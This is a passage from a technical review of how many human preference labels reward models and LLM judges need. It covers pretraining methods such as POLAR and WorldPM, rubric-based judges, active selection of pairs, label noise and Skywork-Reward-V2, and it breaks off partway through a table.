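The team also tested whether the extra stage led to better policies. They fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the company's own preference data, one with the stage and one without, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained using the reward model with the extra stage scored 1.1 to 7.9 points higher on all five internal benchmarks. It also scored 93.1 on Arena Hard, a public test of difficult requests, compared with 91.1 for the other policy. The paper does not give the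 number of comparisons in the company's data, so we cannot relate these gains to the amount of labelled data.

### Learning to tell policies apart

Forum votes are cheap, but they are limited in number and reflect the tastes of forum users. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a method that needs no votes, POLAR, which trains a reward model to recognise whether the same policy wrote two texts.

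The reasoning starts from the KL penalty. For a given reward r and penalty strength β, the best possible policy π* satisfies

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π₀ is the starting policy. A reward function therefore amounts to a description of how the desired policy differs from the starting one. Dou and colleagues concluded that a model could first learn to detect differences between policies in general, and find out later from human labels which differences are desirable.

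To create a training example, they took the opening of a text, x, and chose two language models at random from a pool of 184, which included saved intermediate versions of one model. One model wrote two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and the other wrote one, b. The reward model read the opening together with a pair of continuations and gave the pair a single score. Training minimised

loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

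This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but the labels come from knowing which model wrote each text. The reward model learns to score a pair of texts higher when the same model wrote both than when different models wrote them.

Human judgement enters during fine-tuning. Annotators ranked three responses to each prompt, and the best of them became the reference answer. The loss then had the same form:

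loss = −log σ( r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, third) )

The final reward model scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer, so it needs a good one for every prompt. For reinforcement learning, the team had strong language models write references for 1.25 million prompts, with no human involvement.

An example in the paper shows how much the wording of the reference can matter. The prompt asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gave the correct answer, three, in one short sentence. A similar sentence with the correct answer scored −1.3. A response that counted the letters one by one and also reached three scored −6.5, more than five points lower, because its form differed from the reference. The wrong answers scored below −9.5, so both correct responses still ranked above them.

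Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR used 3.6 trillion tokens and ran on 912 processors for 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours. Fine-tuning took about eight processor-hours.

POLAR also needed a fair number of human labels. Its fine-tuning set had 150,000 examples, each with three ranked responses, which is more than four times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data. Dou and colleagues call this a large saving, but their comparisons with Skywork-Reward-8B, a rival reward model, and WorldPM don't support that claim. They list 40 million labelled samples for Skywork, but elsewhere in the same paper they give its training set as 80,000 pairs, which is smaller than POLAR's. They list about 15.1 million for WorldPM, but almost all of those are forum votes, not paid labels.

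The ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, is more informative. The team fine-tuned three versions of the reward model on the same human rankings and measured how accurately each picked the better of two responses. They then used each version to train an 8-billion-parameter policy and tested the result on 20 benchmarks. The policy averaged 56.5 before this training.

| Version of the reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Policy average, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy average, 7B |
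|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full POLAR | 74.0% | 62.6 | 76.3% | 63.2 |
| No pretraining | 72.6% | 59.5 | 76.5% | 60.8 |
| No pretraining and no reference answer | 63.3% | 57.6 | 70.8% | 59.7 |

Removing the pretraining from the 7-billion-parameter reward model left its preference accuracy unchanged but lowered the policy's average score by 2.4 points. At 1.8 billion parameters, the policy's average score fell by 3.2 points. The 1.8-billion reward model with pretraining produced a better policy than the 7-billion one without it. Pretraining made almost no difference at either size on the harmlessness part of the preference test.

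The reference answer accounts for much of POLAR's accuracy. Also removing it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by another 5.7 points, but the policy's average by only 1.0. Comparing POLAR with an ordinary reward model therefore mixes the effect of pretraining with the benefit of seeing a reference answer.

Human labels were still necessary. The 1.8-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3% on the preference test after pretraining alone, compared with 72.6% with only the human rankings and 74.0% with both. Dou and colleagues ran the ablation only with the full 150,000 examples, so a developer cannot tell from it whether 50,000 would be enough with pretraining.

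### Reward models from raw web text

*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used even simpler data. The researchers cut mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens and treated the first 512 as a prompt and the rest as the response. The real continuation counts as the better response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch count as worse. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, so a small amount of text yields many comparisons. The whole training set was 11 million tokens, or roughly 7,000 passages.

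These comparisons are only useful if the wrong continuations are hard to reject. Allowing the cuts to fall in the middle of sentences kept neighbouring passages from the same page together in a batch, so the wrong continuations were often about the right subject. The average gain on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, was 7.7 points with these cuts and 0.8 points when sentences stayed whole.

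The 7.7-point gain was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which improved by up to 16.1 points on maths and 5.4 on safety. These are the highest gains at any point in training, selected using the benchmark's own labels. The model also started low, averaging about 26% before training across five different random output layers, and reached 36.2% after training. The team's best model, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 57.0%.

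The team then used the Qwen-based reward model to train policies on maths problems. One 3-billion-parameter policy solved 26.8% of the problems on the MATH test before training and 42.0% after. When trained with two Skywork reward models instead, whose developers had used 26 million curated comparisons, it reached 41.9% and 43.9%.

A control experiment shows that the web text accounts for only 2.1 of the 15.2 points. The policy reached 39.9% when it trained on scores from the same Qwen model with a random output layer, before any reward training. In the paper's three other pairings of a policy with a maths test, the web text added between 0.7 and 1.1 points. This kind of test is a poor way to measure how much labels help, because an untrained reward model does almost as well on it as one trained on 26 million comparisons.

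Fan and colleagues did not fine-tune their reward models on human labels, leaving that to future work. Their results suggest that raw text can teach a reward model something about which responses fit a prompt, but do not establish how many human comparisons this could replace.

### Converting accuracy into labels

Two learning curves, one with pretraining and one without, show how many labels pretraining saves. If the pretrained model reaches 70% accuracy with 1,000 comparisons and the other needs 3,000, pretraining saves 2,000 comparisons at that accuracy. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* plots such curves, but it reports only the difference in accuracy at a given number of comparisons, not the number of comparisons saved.

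A rough conversion is possible, because *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size. Each doubling of the labels then adds about the same number of points. If a doubling adds s points, a gain of g points is worth as much as multiplying the number of labels by

2^(g/s)

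In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment with summaries, accuracy on the validation posts rose by 6.2 points as the number of comparisons grew from 1,000 to 5,000, or about 2.7 points per doubling. At that rate, raising accuracy by 5 points would take 3.7 times as many comparisons, and raising it by 1 point would take 1.3 times as many.

Pretraining can save as many labels on a larger dataset even when it adds less accuracy. For example, if it adds 5 points at 500 comparisons and 1 point at 5,000, the first gain would replace about 1,300 further comparisons and the second about 1,500. These figures are only an illustration, since the accuracy gained per doubling of comparisons comes from a single task and falls as accuracy approaches the limit set by disagreement among labellers.

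WorldPM's results allow a more direct but imperfect comparison. Averaged over the 18 tests, the 72-billion-parameter model with pretraining and 7,000 comparisons scored 81.3. Without pretraining, it scored 79.6 with 100,000 comparisons and 82.0 with 800,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 78.5, 76.7 and 78.6. Taken at face value, pretraining reduced the number of labels needed for a similar score by a factor of more than ten for the larger model and about a hundred for the smaller one.

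There are good reasons not to rely on those ratios. Among the pretrained 72-billion-parameter models, the one with 7,000 comparisons scored slightly higher than the one with 100,000, so comparisons from different datasets are not worth the same. Eight of the 18 tests, most of them in maths, code or factual knowledge, have answers that can be checked objectively, and the forum data helped most on tests of this kind. On the votes of Chatbot Arena users, the 72-billion-parameter model with pretraining and 7,000 comparisons scored 66.7, which is 1.4 points below the version with 800,000 comparisons and no pretraining.

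For safety judgements, the results do not support even a rough estimate of how much labelling pretraining on preference data saves. At 72 billion parameters, it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt once the fine-tuning set was large. The results are therefore not good evidence that a developer can collect fewer labels when training a grader for harmful outputs.

Equal accuracy may also be the wrong point of comparison. By that standard, POLAR's pretraining would appear to save no labels at 7 billion parameters, yet it produced a noticeably better policy. To measure the saving that matters for training, researchers would have to vary the number of human labels and compare the resulting policies, which is much more expensive than scoring a reward model on a fixed test.

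## How few labels does a general model need to act as a judge?

A prompted judge can work with no training labels, because its developer writes the standard in the prompt instead of teaching it through comparisons. Between 70 and about 2,000 comparisons can improve the written standard, and developers have used 3,000 to 40,000 examples to fine-tune judges. Prompting, like preference-model pretraining, relies on what the model learned earlier. It does not show whether the judge's verdicts are right, so a judge with no training labels still needs audit labels.

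### How developers build a judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the basic forms of the method. The judge compares two responses or grades one, and the prompt may include a correct answer for reference.

The written standard can be one sentence about helpfulness or a long policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a classification with its reasoning. OpenAI's earlier *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) splits a safety policy into short statements, for example that a response criticises the user for asking. A prompted model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities feed into the reward. The developer can also put a few labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting).

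Most judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the number of errors to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced it to 3.

Fine-tuning changes the judge's weights as well. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate written judgements that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of judgements on the same case, j⁺ with the right verdict and j⁻ with the wrong one, and minimises

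loss = −log σ( β · log[ P(j⁺)/P₀(j⁺) ] − β · log[ P(j⁻)/P₀(j⁻) ] )

where P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability before DPO began. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a scaled log-ratio in place of the score. A third option is reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the verdict matches the label. In all three, one labelled comparison can produce many training examples, because the model can write many different judgements of it.

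### Why a written standard can replace comparisons

A comparison label carries at most one bit of information. It records which response was preferred, A or B, but not why. If the better responses in a dataset are usually also longer, a handful of pairs isn't enough to distinguish quality from length. The developer needs more pairs, including some in which the shorter response is better. An instruction to ignore length applies to every prompt, if the model can follow it.

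A general model may be able to act as a judge without new training labels, but this depends on its earlier training, which also used labels. Zheng and colleagues chose models like GPT-4 as judges partly because reinforcement learning from human feedback had already brought them close to human preferences.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, used labelled comparisons to write the judging criteria. For each comparison, a language model proposed criteria that would explain the label. It then judged the pair using those criteria and, if the verdict was wrong, revised them, up to ten times. After every ten comparisons, a selection step kept the criteria that differed most from one another. New criteria soon stopped adding anything, and the process ended after 70 comparisons with about 60 criteria, which the team grouped under five headings. Seventy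 labels carry at most 70 bits, so most of the judge's accuracy must come from the underlying model.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,000 human-labelled comparisons to improve a standard that experts had written. A model proposed edits, a large judge applied each edited version to all the comparisons, and the search continued from the versions that agreed best with the labels. The judge uses the resulting standard to draw up criteria for each new pair of responses. It lists the differences between the two, chooses criteria with weights w, and gives each a score v from −2 to 2. A program then calculates the overall preference as the weighted average, Σwv / Σw.

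These comparisons count as training labels because they shaped the wording of the standard. Revising the standard raised a 235-billion-parameter judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Both teams tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compared it with a scalar reward model built on the same model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. JudgeBench contains difficult reasoning problems, and the last column shows results on a Chinese-language test of people's preferences.

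| Grader, all based on Qwen3-8B | Comparisons used | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Chinese preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge, basic prompt | 0 | 74.4 | 86.9 | 73.1 | – |
| Judge, expert-written prompt | 0 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 78.6 | – |
| Judge, five comparisons in the prompt | 5 | 72.6 | 86.8 | 67.7 | – |
| Judge, standard from Xie and colleagues | 70 | 80.9 | 88.3 | 75.7 | – |
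| Judge, standard from Jia and colleagues | about 2,000 | 75.1 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 73.5 |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 26 million | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 76.4 |

With 70 comparisons, the judge beat the scalar model on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and scored 93.5% on the original RewardBench against the scalar model's 93.7%. But the expert-written prompt, with no comparisons, produced about 70% of the improvement on RewardBench 2. The 70 comparisons did more for consistency. Averaged over four tests, including the original RewardBench, the basic prompt scored 81.8, the expert-written one 82.3 and the learned standard 84.6. Xie and colleagues got almost the same average, 84.4, when GPT-4 supplied the labels instead of people.

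The judge from Jia and colleagues averaged 82.6 overall, against 77.6 for the scalar model. Its lead came entirely from RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which depend heavily on spotting errors. It trailed by 2.9 points on the Chinese preference test, even though the team had adapted the standard to that test with another small set of comparisons.

A stronger scalar model from the same Skywork series, based on Llama, averaged 90.9 on the four tests that Xie and colleagues used. The best judge they tried, Claude 4 Sonnet with the learned standard, averaged 88.9.

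### Labelled examples in the prompt

Adding comparisons directly to the prompt is less reliable than using them to write a standard. Adding five lowered Qwen3-8B's average, as the table shows, and also lowered the averages of the two stronger judges in that experiment. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), five annotated examples per criterion changed the agreement of four small judges by +11.8, +8.3, +5.1 and −0.2 points. There were only 44 usable test cases, and the paper reports an uncertainty of about 30 points either way, so all four changes could be noise.

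Examples seem to help more when they come from the same task the model will judge. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) studied search results that assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, had graded for relevance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Giving a Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge 16 graded results for each search topic raised α by about 0.04 to 0.08 on five collections of short passages, but made no real difference on two collections of longer documents. With 64 labels per topic, the gains on passages were 0.11 to 0.15.

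The labels helped more when another model, Claude Opus 5.5, used them to write small grading programs for each topic. On three passage collections, 16 labels raised the programs' α by 0.096 to 0.166, and more than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each relevance grade. Covering the grades mattered, because three labels on the results that best matched the search terms, which an assessor would naturally read first, had no clear effect. Selecting labels to cover the grades required knowing the grades beforehand, so the gains show what well-chosen labels could achieve rather than what an assessor would get in practice.

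At 16 labels per topic, the 142 topics in those three collections required 2,272 labels. The study had no scalar reward model, but it trained a small classifier for each topic on the same 16 labels, and the Sonnet judge agreed with the assessors better than the classifiers did on five of the seven collections. Classifiers in earlier work, with 64 to 256 labels per topic, did better than the programs did with 16.

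A developer can also use labels to interpret verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) fits a formula that turns the verdicts of a panel of judges into probabilities. With 75 labels, a panel of all the judges reached a log loss on RewardBench that a panel of the top five needed more than 300 labels to match.

### Fine-tuning on 3,000 to 40,000 examples

In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) train a judge on 3,000 comparisons, though they call their method "few-shot". The comparisons come from a public Skywork collection that mixes human and model labels. The judge, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes several judgements of each comparison, and the method pairs every right judgement with every wrong one for DPO. For example, two right and three wrong judgements give six pairs. Training puts more weight on pairs in which the model was confident of both judgements.

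The judge scored 80.4% on RewardBench. The same model without this training scored 65.0%, and a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same 3,000 comparisons scored 61.2%. The reward model is a weak baseline. It did worse than guessing on two other tests (46.7% and 44.2%), so something probably went wrong in its training. The comparison is fairer on a medical test, where the judge scored 83% and the reward model 68% after training on 3,000 medical pairs. GPT-4o scored 81% without training on those pairs.

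*C2* (2026) used 5,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and had a model write both helpful and misleading criteria for them. The resulting Qwen3-8B judge averaged 78.5%, the same as a judge using criteria from a model four times its size. All four baselines were judges or untrained models, so the result does not show how the method compares with a scalar reward model.

Some training labels need no human judgement, because a program can check which answer is right. One reason to train on such problems is that the judges tested in *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave wrong verdicts on 15% to 35% of the problems they could solve themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 10 to a maths problem, but as a judge it criticised the response that reached 10 and chose the one that reached 4.

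S2J trains the model to solve the problem before judging. Half the reward is for the right verdict and half for the right solution. The 20,000 training pairs included maths and knowledge questions and human comparisons from HelpSteer3. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 66.9% to 72.7%.

Problems with checkable answers could not replace the human comparisons. Training on maths alone raised accuracy on a test of objective correctness from 56.7% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy on a test of human preferences from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding the knowledge questions brought accuracy on the preference test back to 59.8%, still below where it started, and adding the human comparisons raised it to 64.3%.

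S2J also benefited indirectly from many more labels, because a Skywork scalar reward model scored the judge's own answers to open-ended prompts during training. The results do not compare S2J with a scalar reward model.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained the largest judge in this group, which has 32 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 20,000 examples, about four fifths of them judgements and the rest ordinary conversation. GPT-4o wrote the judgements, and the team kept only those that matched the dataset's existing label whichever order the responses were shown in. They used the cases that GPT-4o got wrong or judged inconsistently for a second stage, DPO on 20,000 pairs of the new model's own judgements. The underlying labels came from public datasets, some labelled by people and some by models, so the total of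 40,000 across the two stages is not a count of human labels.

The judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. Most of the gain came from the second stage, since applying it directly to the general model gave 91.8%. Doubling the DPO pairs to 40,000 made little difference. Yu and colleagues compared their judge only with other generative models. The Skywork scalar model based on Qwen3-8B scores 93.7% on the same benchmark with a quarter of the parameters, but it was trained on 26 million comparisons.

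A higher benchmark score did not always mean better predictions of what people prefer. Sun, Yu and colleagues retested a 7-billion-parameter judge trained by the same two-stage method. It scored 9.1 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RewardBench but 0.6 points lower on the test of human preferences.

### Changing the standard, and the price of each verdict

The strongest argument for a prompted judge is that it can be changed quickly. If a safety team decides that a new kind of request is harmful, it can edit the policy the same day, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons and retraining. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for emerging harms and when a developer has too few samples to train a classifier. But OpenAI also says in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate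 than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from the policy. It may be worth collecting those labels for a harm that is well understood and stable.

Written reasons help a developer find mistakes, because the developer can see which criterion a verdict depended on and correct it. But they are weaker evidence that the verdict is right. For example, the Qwen judge that rejected the correct answer of 10 also gave a step-by-step explanation.

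A general model also has biases as a judge. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. When the verdicts differed, it usually favoured the first answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. Padding a list with reworded copies of its own items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. These models are old, and the last result suggests that stronger ones are fooled less often by such tricks. Developers still commonly run each comparison in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie, which doubles the number of calls.

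A scalar reward model can have a length bias too, and a written standard may reduce it. Xie and colleagues used their judge to label training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy and compared it with a policy trained on Skywork's scores. The two policies were about level on Arena Hard, where theirs scored 54.2% and the Skywork-trained one scored 55.1%. After an adjustment for style, theirs scored 57.0% and the other 50.3%.

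The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, one expert-written prompt scored higher than another on RewardBench 2 (83.2% to 74.3%) but lower on JudgeBench (71.4% to 75.4%). A developer without labels would have had no way to choose between them. But *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) found that rewording the standard changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same wording. Its judge only had to decide whether answers to questions about medical images were correct, which leaves less room for interpretation than a general preference.

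Each verdict also takes far more compute than a scalar score, because the judge has to write text. When Jia and colleagues trained a policy with their judge, scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, more than generating the responses did, and the judge ran on 128 processors. However, the policy averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for one trained with a scalar reward model. With InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes, judging every response against another in both orders would take 512,000 calls.

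One way to avoid this expense is to use the model only once per task, to write a grading program. The programs from Agichtein and colleagues cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic to write and needed no model calls after that, so they became cheaper than the Sonnet judge after about 200 to 350 documents. They were much less accurate when a weaker model wrote them.

### Audit labels for a judge that needed no training labels

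GPT-4 needed no human votes to act as a judge. Zheng and colleagues used about 3,000 expert votes to check its judgments, and found that it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure applies to their questions and prompt. A change to the task, the grading standard or the underlying model calls for another check.

Human labels are still needed when a second model is used as a judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to classify how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them, and checked it against 320 human labels. Llama agreed with 82.2% of the labels, and the second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with 81.9%. Both did worst on the question of what became of the disputed claim, which was also where the human annotators agreed least. If the two judges had only been compared with each other,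 any mistakes they shared would have looked like correct answers.

Auditing a judge can easily take more labels than adapting it. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat countries in conflict, had labels for 199 pairs of responses. It used 20 to revise the judge's prompt, in at most two rounds, and held out the other 179 to score the judge once, after the prompt was final. However, the annotators had seen an earlier judge's assessments while labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that this inflates the agreement of any judge that resembles the earlier one. The single annotator in *Adapt or Calibrate?* avoided this problem by grading 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, but one person's labels can't be used to measure how often a second person would have disagreed.

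## Can better-chosen or better-quality labels replace many labels?

The evidence is stronger for better-quality labels than for better-chosen ones. In one large project, labels from annotators with guidelines and research tools improved a reward model eight times as much as labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses. Choosing which pairs to label has cut the number needed to about a sixth when the labels train a policy directly, but only to about two-thirds when they train a reward model. A language model supplied the labels in that experiment.

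### Which pairs are worth labelling

In active learning, a model's current predictions determine which examples people label next. A reward model developer might have thousands of unlabelled response pairs but only enough money to label a few hundred.

Fisher information measures how much a label should narrow the estimate of a model's weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of features. Let d be the list of differences between the two responses' features, and p the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. Labelling the pair then adds

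p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

to the information about the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the model cannot predict the label, and close to zero when the answer is obvious. The factor d dᵀ is small when the two responses have nearly the same features.

In the simplest case there is one feature with a weight of 1, so d is also the difference in score. A difference of 0.2 gives 0.01 units of information, a difference of 2.4 gives the maximum of 0.44, and a difference of 8 gives 0.02. Labels on nearly identical or very unequal responses therefore give little information. With thousands of features, however, two very different responses can have the same score because their strengths and weaknesses cancel out, and a label on such a pair is very informative.

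A good batch also needs variety. If all its pairs differ in the same respect, the labels reveal nothing about the other weights. D-optimal design therefore looks for the batch whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. There are far too many possible batches to try them all, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They add up the information from all the candidates to get a matrix M, and rank each pair by how much the determinant depends on it. This is proportional to

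p(1 − p) · dᵀM⁻¹d

The pairs at the top of the ranking have uncertain outcomes and differ in ways that few other candidates do.

### Selecting pairs round by round

Each round of the experiment had three steps:

1. The team drew 500 prompts at random, each with ten responses. That makes 45 possible pairs per prompt and 22,500 in all, of which 20,000 became candidates.
2. The current reward model supplied p and d for each candidate, and the selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs.
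3. The team added the new labels to the old ones and retrained the reward model.

The reward model was a small network that took fixed embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) as input, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took minutes. Other open reward models provided the labels instead of humans.

The team compared eight ways of selecting pairs, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and responses from three language models. Two versions of D-optimal selection did best at ranking responses and at picking a good one out of 500, and their results varied less between runs. Smaller batches worked better. The paper shows the saving in learning curves but doesn't state how many labels were saved.

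Comparing answers to different prompts with each other made every method more efficient. A reward model can make these comparisons because it can score any text, but a person may struggle to say whether a good poem is better than good tax advice.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues against aiming for precise weights, because a reward model only has to predict which response wins. Once the plausible range for the score difference between two responses lies entirely above or below zero, the pair needs no more labels, however wide the range is. Zhao and Jun would use labels on pairs whose range still includes zero, which are mostly near-ties. These pairs can need many labels, since in their analysis halving the score difference quadruples the number needed to settle a pair.

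Near-ties also matter less for some uses, because a policy that picks the slightly worse of two almost equal responses loses very little reward. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the responses correctly, not just find the best one.

### ActiveUltraFeedback and its one-sixth saving

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gets its best results from pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. Its system takes 64 prompts at a time and collects one response to each prompt from each of 30 open language models. A group of small reward models predicts each response's score, and the spread of their predictions gives a plausible range for that score. A selection rule then picks two responses per prompt, a judge based on Qwen3-235B labels the pair, and the small reward models train on the new labels before the next batch.

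The team proposed two selection rules. DRTS draws a random score for each response from its plausible range and takes the response with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair of responses whose scores could differ most within those ranges.

The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from training on about 60,000 prompts. The policies were trained with DPO, which here uses the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The policies' gains are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward models' gains are on RewardBench 2.

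| Selection rule | Judge's average score out of 5 (better / worse response) | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random pair | 4.5 / 3.6 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 3.7 / 3.2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 4.9 / 4.6 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | 4.8 / 2.0 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 / 2.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no labels | 4.5 / 2.9 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

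With DRTS or DeltaUCB, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The method in the last row had the highest average and used no labels. It treats a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. It did much worse with two other training algorithms and when training reward models, so it is not a general substitute for labels.

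Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full original dataset, about a third fewer pairs than it contains. Even the advantage over random selection is uncertain. Over five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB improved the reward model by an average of 27.7 and 28.2 points, almost the same as the 27.8 points from a single run with random pairs. The policy gains held up better when the experiment was repeated, at 11.4 and 10.1 points.

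The selection system's small reward models also used features from an already trained Skywork reward model, which a developer collecting the first labels in a new field would not have. The results also don't show how many human labels the method would save. The judge's preferences matched people's only 62.7% of the time on one benchmark. Generating 30 responses per prompt takes a lot of compute, though a pool of ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, was still competitive for training policies.

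### How much a careful label is worth

Fisher information can also be used to calculate how many noisy labels match one clean label. If random mistakes reverse a share q of the labels, each label on a near-tie carries (1 − 2q)² as much information as a clean one. With 10% of labels reversed, it takes about 1.6 noisy labels to match one clean label, and with 30% reversed, about six. This formula applies only to random mistakes. If labellers consistently favour longer answers, collecting more of their labels will not correct the bias.

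In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin reversed labels in four public preference datasets to test the effect of noise. They concluded that reward models tolerate 30% to 40% reversed labels. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to 65% has kept 93% of its accuracy but lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

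The study also found that the relevance of the data can matter more than its size. On RewardBench, training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Selecting pairs with dissimilar wording often helped a 350-million-parameter model, but made little difference to models with 1 billion parameters or more. The paper recommends that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much better a model does when trained on the whole set than on 10% to 25% of it.

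### Skywork-Reward-V2: people check a small part

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how they built the 26 million comparisons behind the Skywork reward models. They started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. The first stage covered up to a million pairs and ran for eight rounds:

1. Annotators checked some of the pairs. They could search the web and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
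2. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs.
3. For each human-checked pair that the reward model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. It retrieved fewer when the model was right, depending on how confident it was.
4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

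The second stage processed the remaining pairs without human labour. A pair kept its existing label if that label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Language models judged the other pairs again, so they relabelled only some of the 40 million pairs. The team also trained a second reward model on human-checked pairs alone and used it as a further filter. In a later check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept.

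The paper reports fewer than 500,000 human-checked pairs. The actual number may be much lower, since the annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, that many labels would have cost between about $8,000 and $80,000. They all count as training labels, because the team used them to choose between versions of the reward model, find its weak spots and train the second filter.

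Simply pooling existing data didn't help. The team trained a reward model on each of the popular public datasets and another on all of them together. The pooled model averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the best model trained on a single dataset. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the curated pairs, averaged 85.8.

After eight rounds, which included correcting labels that looked wrong, the reward model scored 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. Labels also helped more when annotators had more information and better tools. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and responses raised the score by 0.4 points from 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of the task and guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models.

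None of this shows how few human labels would have been enough. The numbers of human and model labels grew together from round to round, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Many weak labels or a few expert ones?

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, accurate ones. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as science questions and reading comprehension. A 0.5-billion-parameter model produced the cheap labels, and the correct answers stood in for expensive expert labels. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the expert ones.

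In the table, an expert label costs 1 unit and a weak label costs 0.1. The second column gives the best mix for the basic method. The last two columns show the effect of adding two weakly labelled examples to the prompt, or of using expert labels on the examples where the model's predictions were least certain after the first stage (uncertainty sampling).

| Budget | Weak share of labels | Accuracy, basic method | Two examples in the prompt | Uncertainty sampling |
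|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
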